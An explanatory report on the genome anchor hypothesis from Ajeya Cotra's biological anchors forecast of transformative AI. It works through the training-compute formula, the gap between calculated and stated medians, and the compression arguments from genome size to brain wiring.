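# The genome anchor: using the information in the human genome to estimate the size and training cost of transformative AI

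## Background: parameters, training compute and biological anchors

The genome anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the world economy. It assumes that the finished system would use roughly as much computation per second as a human brain, and that training would have to set only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, around 750 million. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might become affordable to build. The report considers six hypotheses, and Cotra gave this one a probability of about 10 percent.

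A network with 750 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, is small by the standards of the field. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had about twice as many, and people did not generally expect it to transform the economy soon. Understanding why someone might still take the smaller figure seriously requires knowing what parameters do in a network, and what a genome and a brain contain by comparison.

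### Networks, parameters and FLOP

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input might be a list of the pixel brightnesses in a photograph, and the output a single number for how likely the photograph is to show a dog rather than a cat. The programmer chooses the pattern of the calculation but doesn't set the multipliers or write rules for telling dogs from cats. The multipliers are called the network's parameters, or weights, and they start out random.

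Training sets a network's parameters. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes a network that receives a million labelled photographs and adjusts its parameters slightly after each one, making the right answer more likely on similar pictures. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each parameter, the computer works out which direction of change would have reduced the error on the latest examples, then moves the parameter a small step that way.

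A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. For example, a single unit with inputs 2, 1 and 4 and parameters 0.5, −1 and 0.25 outputs (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.25 × 4) = 1. Each parameter requires one multiplication and roughly one addition. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a plain network with a million parameters uses about 2 million FLOP to process a photograph. Training also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The network's training compute is therefore about 6 million FLOP per photograph, or 6 trillion FLOP for a million photographs.

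FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine performs it. A slow machine running for a year can therefore use the same training compute as a fast one running for a day.

Two FLOP per parameter is only the simplest case. An image network may apply the same small set of parameters to every patch of the picture, using each one many times in one forward pass. Cotra puts the usual range at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass. The genome anchor would need a ratio in the millions if taken as a description of a real network.

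This report writes large numbers as powers of ten. A one followed by twelve zeros is 10^12, or 1e12, and 3e33 means 3 × 10^33. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so quantities three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a thousand. The dog-and-cat network took 6e12 FLOP to train. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP, according to the essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is about ten orders of magnitude more. On this scale, a factor of two or three, such as the extra compute needed to work out the adjustments, rarely matters.

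### Genomes and brains

A bit is the information in one choice between two options, and eight bits make a byte. A genome is an organism's DNA sequence, written with the four letters A, C, G and T. DNA has two strands, and each letter on one strand determines its partner on the other, so biologists count base pairs. Each base pair is one choice among four options, which takes two bits, so four base pairs fit in a byte. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or about 750 million bytes. This count includes every base pair, whether or not it has a function in the organism.

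A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template for making a product, usually a protein. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Neurons influence one another through junctions called synapses. Cotra works with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which is at least a hundred thousand for every byte in the genome. Cotra treats a network's parameters as broadly analogous to synapses, since both set how strongly one unit acts on the next.

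The synapse count also gives a rough figure for how much the brain computes. Cotra explained the reasoning in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP, giving a central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Neurons may well do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so a neuron's internal computation would have to be a thousand times that of a synaptic firing to dominate the total. The estimate comes from a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith and is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. Critics usually object that the brain is so poorly understood that it must do more computation than the estimate allows for.

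Cotra raised the figure by one order of magnitude, to 1e16, for an artificial system. She added a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes), then subtracted one because the system would not need to match everything a brain can do.

### What the 2020 report set out to estimate

Cotra defines transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution had. In terms of economic growth, it would make the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, double every two and a half. A transformative model is a single trained network that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. One example is a "virtual human", a model that can do any job people do over the internet, about as well and as cheaply as they do it, and that any firm can copy at will. Cotra thinks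 this would be enough, though a less capable model might be too. She deliberately leaves open whether the system has feelings or thinks as people do.

She asked when the computation needed to train such a model would become affordable. The answer depends on how much training compute would be needed with the methods of 2020, and on when some developer could pay for that much. The genome anchor is used to estimate only the first. The second depends on hardware prices, better algorithms and willingness to spend.

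In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had already based forecasts on biology. They estimated the brain's computing power and asked when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that a computer fast enough to run a human brain is no use without the right program, and that these forecasts underestimated the cost of finding it. Training is a way of searching for that program, so she estimated the cost of training.

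One could instead extrapolate from what AI systems have achieved so far. Cotra distrusts this because people don't agree on what to plot. Some had told her that AI had automated 0.1 percent of jobs and had a thousand years to go, and others that it had mastered vision, hearing, movement and language, which only had to be combined. She prefers biological quantities because they at least come in units. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which quantity is relevant, and her own candidates differ by fourteen orders of magnitude.

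In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, Cotra described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". The report is best known for estimating that transformative AI would arrive around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that date no longer plausible and says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This is not evidence against any one anchor, since the date also depended on projections of prices, algorithms and spending.

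### Subjective seconds and effective horizon length

A model's speed depends on the hardware it runs on, so clock time is a poor measure of how much experience it has had. Cotra instead counts in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. In her example, quoted in a guide to the report by the research organisation Epoch AI, people read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 3,000 words in a second of clock time goes through roughly a thousand subjective seconds. By the same conversion, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens (words and pieces of words) come to about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

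Measuring computation per subjective second makes models and brains comparable. If a model runs at a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads a thousand times as fast as a person, it uses the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain.

The other quantity is effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes on average to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Each such stretch of experience is one data point. In conversation with Filan, Cotra gave examples with increasingly long horizons. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately. A program playing a ten-minute game of StarCraft gets feedback at the end, when it wins or loses. A student works for an hour on a hard maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. In the longest case, an animal lives for years,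 and the only feedback is whether it reproduced.

The horizon matters because it multiplies the training compute. If the model uses the same computation for every subjective second, an hour-long data point requires 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second data point.

A long task can have a short effective horizon. A game of Dota, a team video game, takes about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on complete essays.

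Researchers strongly disagree about whether the most important abilities break up in this way, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her case for the long end assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection seems to have tuned that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, and it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two nearly identical learners is better.

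### The six hypotheses

Each hypothesis gives a wide probability distribution over the training compute that a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. The table lists each distribution's median and the probability that Cotra assigned to each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | What it rests on | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e27 (1e28 after adjustment) | 5% |
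| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computation; data points of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Brain-like computation; as many parameters as the genome has bytes; data points of about 1 to 32 subjective years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with data points from 17 subjective minutes to 12 subjective days | 3e34 | 30% |
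| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with data points from 12 subjective days to 32 subjective years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that the true requirement exceeds all six estimates. Epoch AI gives 1e32 and 1e37 for the short and long horizons. Each differs from the figure in Cotra's text by a factor of ten, so the medians are best read as approximate.

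The lifetime and evolution anchors make no assumption about model size. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds in 32 years to get 1e24 FLOP, then added three orders of magnitude, partly because existing systems need far more training than people do. She then adjusted the resulting 1e27 to 1e28 by reducing the probability of the lowest values, because if a transformative model cost little more than the training runs of 2019, some company would probably have built one. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by 1e25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them with nervous systems comparable to a nematode worm's, to get about 1e41 FLOP.

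The other four hypotheses depend on the model's size. They all assume that the model runs on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and that a model with more parameters needs more data points. For the three neural network hypotheses, Cotra kept the ratio of computation to parameters that was common in 2020 and arrived at about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the synapses in a human brain. For the genome anchor, she used 7.5e8 parameters. Although the genome anchor's data points are on average somewhat longer than those of the long-horizon neural network, its median training compute is about 30,000 times lower, entirely because it has fewer parameters.

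## What the genome anchor claims and how its estimate is calculated

Cotra calculates the estimate from the brain's computation, the genome's size, the time between animal generations, and how much data existing networks need for their size.

### The assumptions

The 1e16 FLOP per subjective second needed to run the model is the centre of a wide distribution. Cotra uses the same distribution for the three neural network hypotheses, so the estimated compute needed to run a transformative model is the same under those three as under the genome anchor.

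The distribution for the parameter count is centred on 7.5e8, one parameter for each byte in the human genome. She took the byte count from Wikipedia and thought it much less uncertain than any estimate of the brain's computation, though she hadn't looked into it. She allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, from roughly 750,000 parameters to 750 billion, rather than adjusting the count for the inefficiency of human designs as she had for the brain's computation.

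The estimate assumes one parameter per byte of the genome. The genome has 6e9 bits, so assuming one parameter per bit would make the network eight times as large. No biological fact requires one parameter per byte, but the choice matters little. Under the scaling rule explained below, eight times as many parameters require about five times as much training compute, which is small compared with a thousandfold uncertainty in either direction.

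Cotra assumes that each data point lasts between 1 and 32 subjective years, or 3e7 to 1e9 subjective seconds. The distribution is log-uniform, so every doubling within that range is equally likely, and the median is a little over five years.

The neural network hypothesis has short, medium and long versions, but the genome anchor has only a long one. Epoch AI explains that training under the genome anchor would have the same structure as evolution, with only rare feedback on whether a genome is any good. Unlike the evolution anchor, the genome anchor assumes developers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, because they can use gradients, the calculated directions of improvement that SGD follows.

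Cotra says such training might have a population of agents compete and cooperate in varied simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Training would favour whatever raises an agent's total reward over an episode. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person grades the result. Either way, the hardware would have to run the model much faster than real time. She imagines a few subjective years passing in perhaps a few hours.

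### The calculation

The formula is the same for the genome anchor and the neural network hypotheses:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^a is the number of data points needed, where K is a constant that sets the overall level and a sets how quickly the number grows with P. At Cotra's central value of 0.8 for a, doubling the parameters multiplies the data points by about 1.7.

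Cotra uses K = 1,700 in a worked example about training a model to learn new video games. The printed calculation mistakenly raises the model's FLOP per subjective second (1e11) to the power 0.8, instead of its parameter count (3e9). Her answer of 2e25 FLOP matches what the formula gives with the parameter count, so the constant applies to parameters.

With central values, the calculation for the genome anchor runs as follows:

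1. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 3e7 and 1e9 subjective seconds is about 1.7e8, so H = 1.7e8.
2. Raising 7.5e8 parameters to the power 0.8 gives about 1.26e7. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 2.1e10 data points, or about 28 for every parameter.
3. At 1.7e8 subjective seconds each, these data points add up to about 3.6e18 subjective seconds of experience.
4. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 3.6e34 FLOP, or 4e34 in round numbers.

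The experience in step 3 comes to more than 100 billion subjective years. By comparison, AlphaStar, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play StarCraft, had 400,000 subjective years of practice.

### A tenfold gap

Cotra's stated median is 3e33 FLOP, about a tenth of this result. The same calculation also gives estimates above her medians for the neural network hypotheses, by varying factors. In the table, K is 1,700 throughout and the neural networks have 3e14 parameters.

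| Hypothesis | Typical data point (subjective seconds) | Data points | Calculated FLOP | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor | 1.7e8 | 2.1e10 | 4e34 | 3e33 | 1e33 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 32 | 6.5e14 | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3.2e4 | 6.5e14 | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3.2e7 | 6.5e14 | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

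Cotra's program draws each input at random from its distribution, multiplies the draws, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of training compute. Sampling alone shouldn't lower the median tenfold, because the median of the results is close to the product of the central values if the inputs are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

A smaller K would remove most of the gap. The three neural network hypotheses differ only in horizon, and each typical horizon is a thousand times the one before, so the medians should also rise by a factor of a thousand at each step. Cotra's rise by a factor of about 3,000 and Epoch AI's by about 300. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would fit both sets if the two documents rounded in opposite directions. A K of about 250 produces those values and gives 5e33 for the genome anchor, less than twice Cotra's median. This K is a reconstruction, not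 a documented value.

Some second-hand evidence supports a lower data requirement. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, someone who had built a replica of Cotra's model wrote that it assumes a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1.6e11 data points, with a standard deviation of one and a half orders of magnitude. K = 1,700 gives about 40 times as many. With the commenter's central values, the genome anchor comes to about 9e32 FLOP, below Cotra's median instead of above it, but the long-horizon neural network comes to 5e36, a twentieth of hers. In another rough calculation with a genome-sized parameter count, Cotra assumed about one data point per parameter, which would give 1.3e33 here. This suggests that she usually had fewer than 28 data points per parameter in mind, but it doesn't establish which constant her program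 used, so the tenfold gap remains unexplained.

Research on language models has since changed the scaling rule. nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported a DeepMind finding based on more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For a given amount of compute, developers get the best results by increasing data and parameters in equal proportion, which makes the exponent 1 instead of 0.8. In the comments, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore need ten times more compute than Cotra had calculated in her neural network estimates.

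The genome anchor requires no extrapolation to giant models, because 750 million parameters is well inside the range that DeepMind tested. The commenter with the replica read DeepMind's recommendation as about 21 data points per parameter for a trillion-parameter model. The same ratio at 750 million parameters gives 1.6e10 data points and about 3e34 FLOP, close to the result with K = 1,700.

That agreement concerns only the number of data points. In DeepMind's experiments a data point was a single token, and Cotra assumes that data points lasting years would follow the same rule. Experiments on language models can't test this assumption. A network might need far fewer multi-year examples than tokens if it learned more from each one, or far more if the feedback at the end gave little information about which of its millions of actions had helped.

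nostalgebraist also pointed out an oddity of the method. Cotra fixes the number of parameters in advance, so the discovery that a model of a given size benefits from more data raises her estimate. In practice the same discovery lets developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. For the genome anchor this is a serious limitation, since the whole estimate depends on holding the network at the size of a genome. A developer would instead choose whatever size made training cheapest.

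### Why the estimate falls in the middle

The genome anchor assumes an unusually small parameter count, which lowers its estimate, and longer data points than any other hypothesis that uses them, which raises it.

A neural network with 3e14 parameters has 400,000 times as many as the genome anchor's model. The number of data points scales with the parameter count to the power 0.8, so the larger network needs about 30,000 times as many. But the typical data point is about five times longer under the genome anchor than under the long-horizon neural network hypothesis. The formula therefore implies that the genome anchor requires about 6,000 times less training compute than the long-horizon network. Based on Cotra's medians, it requires about 30,000 times less.

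Compared with the short-horizon network, the genome anchor's network needs fewer data points by the same factor, but each one lasts more than five years instead of about half a minute. That is five million times as long, so training takes nearly 200 times as much computation overall. An ordinary brain-sized network would take as much computation to train as the genome anchor's if its data points lasted about an hour and a half, which falls in Cotra's medium-horizon range.

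The ordering of the hypotheses depends on assuming that a genome-sized parameter count is enough for the long-horizon part of learning. With 3e14 parameters and the same multi-year data points, the formula gives about 1e39 FLOP, more than Cotra's median for the long-horizon network. K doesn't affect the ordering because it cancels out of each comparison.

Errors in F, the estimate of the brain's computation, also affect the hypotheses differently. For an ordinary network, Cotra derives the parameter count from F, so F enters the formula twice. If the brain did ten times as much computation, the training estimate would rise by nearly two orders of magnitude. The genome anchor's estimate would rise only tenfold, because the genome's size doesn't depend on how much computation the brain does. A thousandfold error in the genome-based parameter count changes the anchor's training estimate by a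 factor of about 250.

Her distribution for the genome anchor is narrower than those for the neural networks, partly because she started from a single figure for the number of bytes, whereas her figure for the brain's computation was already a wide range. She adds that uncertainty about the exponent matters less here because the parameter count is similar to those of existing models. The narrower distribution reflects confidence about the length of a DNA sequence, and the step from bytes to parameters is still just as uncertain.

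### Ten million FLOP per parameter

A model with 7.5e8 parameters that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second performs about 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter in that second. At two FLOP per use, it would have to use each parameter nearly seven million times per subjective second.

Cotra estimates that ordinary networks use between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She multiplies the usual 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass by 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. She bases the second range on evidence from humans. Synapses fire at a rate within that range, and a model that handled one word per pass would need only a few passes per second to keep up with a human reader. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds correspond to 4 to 10 passes per second.

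At these ratios, a network running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second has between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The genome anchor's parameter count is far below this range, even allowing for its wide uncertainty. Even with 750 billion parameters, a thousand times the central value, the model would perform about 13,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second.

Some programs use a lot of computation but have few learned parameters. Cotra mentions Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers wrote a general formula for evaluating positions, and the machine set the formula's weights by analysing thousands of master games. Most of Deep Blue's computation went into searching through possible moves, using a method that people had written. Networks can also have more parameters than usual for the amount of computation they use. GShard, a language model from Google, uses only a small fraction of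 its parameters in each forward pass.

The brain performs an estimated 1e15 FLOP/s, which is more than a million for every byte of the genome but only 1 to 10 for every synapse. The genome anchor combines the brain's computation with the genome's size, and whether this makes sense depends on whether a network's parameters are more like genome bytes or synapses.

### The architecture reading and the data reading

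Cotra distinguishes two ways to interpret the hypothesis. On the architecture reading, researchers starting with 2020 methods could design a transformative model with only about 750 million parameters if they tried for two to five years. A real network would then have the ratio of ten million FLOP per parameter. The intuition is that evolution searched among compact genomes that could build large brains, rather than among all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

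On the data reading, the transformative model is an ordinary network, with perhaps 3e14 parameters and the usual ratio of computation to parameters, and it learns most of what it knows from short data points. The genome's size is used only to estimate how much the model has to learn from data points that last years, which Cotra calls the possible "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour. The 7.5e8 in the formula then measures the part of the problem that needs long experience, not the size of the network.

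The formula gives the same number under the architecture reading and the data reading, but different evidence would count against each. A failure to design very compact networks would count against the architecture reading but not the data reading. Evidence that large networks need many more years-long examples than the genome's size suggests would undermine the data reading, even if someone had built a compact network for another purpose.

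Most of the 10 percent probability that Cotra gave the hypothesis comes from the data reading. She thought it unlikely that researchers could quickly find an architecture that worked like a genome and still learned as efficiently as ordinary networks. She found the data reading "somewhat plausible", but no better supported than other ways of estimating the long-horizon share of training. She also argued that if either reading were right, models should already have become better at learning unfamiliar skills.

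The 10 percent applies to the amount of computation more than to the mechanism. Cotra counts a hypothesis as correct if a successful training run uses an amount of compute well within its distribution, even if the run is very different from the one she described. A transformative model trained with 3e33 FLOP would therefore count in favour of the genome anchor even if it had trillions of parameters and none of its training data points were longer than a day, though it would provide very little evidence about genomes.

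Cotra chose her weights by judgement. She first estimated an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, would work, then divided that among the hypotheses. Epoch AI lists slightly different weights for the short-horizon and long-horizon networks but the same 10 percent for the genome anchor. The choice between the two sets of weights has little effect on the report's overall forecast. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution runs from about 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, and the genome anchor's median lies near the middle, close to the medium-horizon network's median.

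### Comparison with real training runs

No developer has come close to using 3e33 FLOP, the genome anchor's median estimate, to train a model. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP, according to Cotra, and Epoch AI puts PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, at about 2.5e24. One of the largest published estimates for any training run is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, and the genome anchor's median is six million times that.

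At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, 3e33 FLOP would have cost $30 quadrillion, around 350 times the annual output of the world economy.

The figure assumes 2020 algorithms, however, and better algorithms reduce the compute required for a given result. In her projections for later years, the genome anchor's requirement halves every three years, which would put it at about 7e32 in 2026. It can fall by at most a factor of about a thousand, reaching 3e30 by 2100.

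Cotra's schedule for algorithmic progress now looks slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes much of the report's error about dates to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200 percent a year instead of the roughly 30 percent she expected. At 200 percent, efficiency triples every year, so six years would reduce the requirement from 3e33 to about 4e30 FLOP. That would use up most of the improvement she allowed for the whole century, and the requirement would still be about 8,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

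Applying that rate to the genome anchor is speculative. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied heavily on a study of image recognition, where a data point is a single picture. Better methods for learning from pictures or text may barely help a model that gets feedback once every five years. They may also make such training unnecessary, and then the cost of the genome anchor's training run would no longer indicate when transformative AI becomes affordable.

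## The compression argument: a small genome builds a large brain

The case for giving the genome anchor so few parameters is an argument about compression. Cotra states it in a sentence, but it has five premises:

1. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections.
2. It therefore holds compact rules for building a brain, and that brain learns the rest.
3. Evolution searched among those rules, not among all possible brains.
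4. The amount of data a search needs grows with the size of the space searched.
5. Human designers could search a similarly small space.

Nobody discussed below disputes that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Most of the disagreement is about what follows from that, especially whether designers could repeat evolution's search.

### Listing every connection

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes the mismatch in size between genome and brain central to an argument about how animals learn. He calculates the length of a complete list of the brain's connections. Identifying the receiving neuron for each synapse takes log2(1e11), or about 37 bits, because there are 1e11 candidates and each bit halves the number remaining. At a thousand synapses per neuron, there are 1e14 synapses, so the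 list takes 3.7e15 bits.

The genome's 6e9 bits are about 600,000 times too few to specify every synapse's target. With 1e15 synapses, the top of Cotra's range, they would be 6 million times too few. Zador says the shortfall is a factor of at least a million, slightly more than his own figures give. If the whole genome encoded only synapse targets, it could specify about 160 million of them, or one for every 600 neurons.

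The list could be made shorter. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 9 bits per synapse. Many connections also run to nearby neurons, which take fewer bits to identify. But Zador notes that recording the strength of each connection would add a few bits. Even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 17,000 times as long as the genome.

The genome of an animal with a small nervous system, by contrast, could hold a literal wiring list. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes just over 8 bits, so the full list would take less than 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome has about 200 million. Zador points out that worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

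Zador wanted to explain how animals do so much so soon after birth. A colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Since the genome can't list every connection in a mammal's brain, it must contain rules for wiring the brain. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may help, because rules that have to be short are more likely to work in many situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring.

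A transformative model has to learn unfamiliar jobs, so the genome anchor needs more than examples of innate behaviour such as burrowing. Zador argues that innate wiring also provides scaffolding for learning. For example, young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make maps is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where they are. The genome's size is a plausible measure of what evolution had to find if most of the genome's contribution to human intelligence is scaffolding of this kind. But if much of that contribution is fixed behaviour, a good part of the genome's information is irrelevant to a transformative model.

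### Description length

The 3.7e15 bits are the length of a list of connections, and the wiring may contain much less information than that. In Zador's simplest example, every neuron in a grid connects to its four nearest neighbours. A list of those connections could have billions of entries, but one rule is enough to specify them all.

An object's description length is the number of bits in the shortest known code that reproduces it. The theoretical minimum is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so any practical figure is the length of the shortest code found so far, and a shorter one may exist.

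The length of the code also depends on what reads it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* notes that evolution can copy, merge and rearrange parts of brains that already work. A complicated new design may then need very few bits. Similarly, a few lines of a high-level programming language can do a lot because most of the complexity is in the language itself, and the cells that read DNA play the same role.

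A short description can also take a lot of computation to carry out. Zador gives the example of a one-line instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. That describes a strong player but leaves all the computation to be done. In a more extreme example, the mathematician Warren Smith's self-published paper *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006) describes programs that meet a mathematical definition of intelligence and have very short code, but would take far too long to do anything useful. A short description is therefore only informative alongside a limit on running time. The genome anchor has such a limit because it separately assumes brain-like computation per subjective second.

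The genome also doesn't have to describe the brain's wiring exactly. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports experiments in which networks are compressed into a genome-like code, and it treats this compression as lossy. The code keeps the useful patterns in the wiring and lets individual connections vary.

### From fewer bits to fewer data points

Learning theory has a standard result that connects description length to data. Suppose a learner has to choose from a finite set H of hypotheses, each of which gets any given example right or wrong. It sees m examples, drawn independently from the same source, and picks any hypothesis that gets all of them right. It wants an error rate of at most ε on new examples and accepts a probability δ of failing to get one. It has enough examples if

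m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

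A rule with 20 on-off switches has 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. For a 10 percent error rate and a 1 percent risk of failure, the learner needs (13.9 + 4.6) / 0.1, or about 185 examples. Adding 20 more switches multiplies the number of settings by about a million but requires only about 139 more examples. The data requirement grows linearly with the number of bits, by about seven examples per bit here.

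There are 2^(6e9) possible sequences of the human genome's length. The natural logarithm of that number is about 4.2e9, so with the same ε and δ the learner needs about 4.2e10 examples to choose among them. It would need about 2.6e16 examples to choose among wiring lists of 3.7e15 bits. In its simplest form, the compression argument is that a wiring list about 600,000 times as long as the genome takes about 600,000 times as many examples to learn.

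The first figure is only twice the 2.1e10 data points that Cotra's formula gives, but this closeness is largely a coincidence. Her formula is based on how real networks learn, not on this bound, and choosing a 1 percent error rate instead of 10 percent would make the first figure twenty times as large.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits, without specifying how. The number of possible genomes, 2^(6e9), has about 1.8 billion digits. Smith estimates that between 3e42 and 4e44 organisms have ever lived, not counting viruses, so evolution has tried almost none of the possible genomes. The small size of the space therefore can't fully explain evolution's success. Small changes to a working genome must also have produced another working organism often enough for selection to have something to choose from.

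The bound also leaves out the computation each example requires. It counts a labelled photograph and a five-year episode as one example each. At Cotra's central values, a single data point for the genome anchor takes about 1.7e24 FLOP, more than ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar.

The examples in the bound are also unusually informative, because one mistake rules out a hypothesis and at least one hypothesis in the set makes no mistakes. In evolution, an animal with a good genome may still die young, and no genome is perfect. When even the best hypothesis makes errors, the standard version of the bound has ε² in place of ε, which at a 10 percent error rate means about ten times as many examples, apart from constant factors.

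The bound gives enough examples for any learner that fits the data, but a learner that prefers simple hypotheses may need far fewer. In a refined version of the bound, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight before seeing any data, and the weights sum to at most one. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P), where P is the weight of the hypothesis the learner chooses. If a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−L), the number of examples needed depends on the length of the chosen description, regardless of how many longer ones were available.

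Large networks seem to have some preference for simplicity. In the lecture slides *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum reports that even GPT models with random, untrained parameters favour simple sequences. He recommends combining a flexible set of hypotheses with a strong bias towards simplicity. This supports the idea that description length governs how much data a learner needs. It also undermines the idea that a network with 3e14 parameters must need data in proportion to its size. Such a network might get much of the saving in data without anyone designing a genome-like code, which would favour the data reading of the genome anchor over the architecture reading.

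### Baum's compact program

Eric Baum, a physicist who moved into machine learning, based a theory of the mind on the same reasoning sixteen years before Cotra's report. *What is Thought?* (Baum, 2004) argues that a compact program can behave effectively in a complicated world only if it has captured some of the world's structure. It has no room for a separate rule for every case, so it must reuse its code. Baum thinks this program is in our DNA, and he compares the genome to source code and the brain to the running program. He argues that people learn quickly because their DNA has already narrowed down what is worth considering.

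Baum also has an explanation for how evolution could search so well. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) uses limb development as an example. The genome gives concise instructions for growing bones, but doesn't specify the exact position of every muscle, nerve and blood vessel. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there, nerves grow towards muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. A mutation that changes the bone therefore doesn't need matching mutations in everything else. A single mutation in a fly can produce an extra pair of wings, or legs where the antennae should be. These are of little use to the fly, but they are complete structures, and a search that moves between complete structures gets much further than one that mostly produces broken ones.

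Baum's estimate of the program's size is far below 750 million bytes, and Smith reports the calculation with updated figures. Humans have about 23,000 genes, and spelling out a typical protein of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits. But many different sequences can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 1e11 random protein fragments could bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. A fixed list of random sequences should therefore contain a working one within about the first 1e11 entries, and writing down its position takes 37 bits. The figure for synapses is the same only because there happen to be about 1e11 neurons. Multiplying 37 bits by the number of genes, and doubling to allow for regulation, gives about 1.7 million bits, or 210,000 bytes. Baum's own total was over four times larger because of an arithmetic error.

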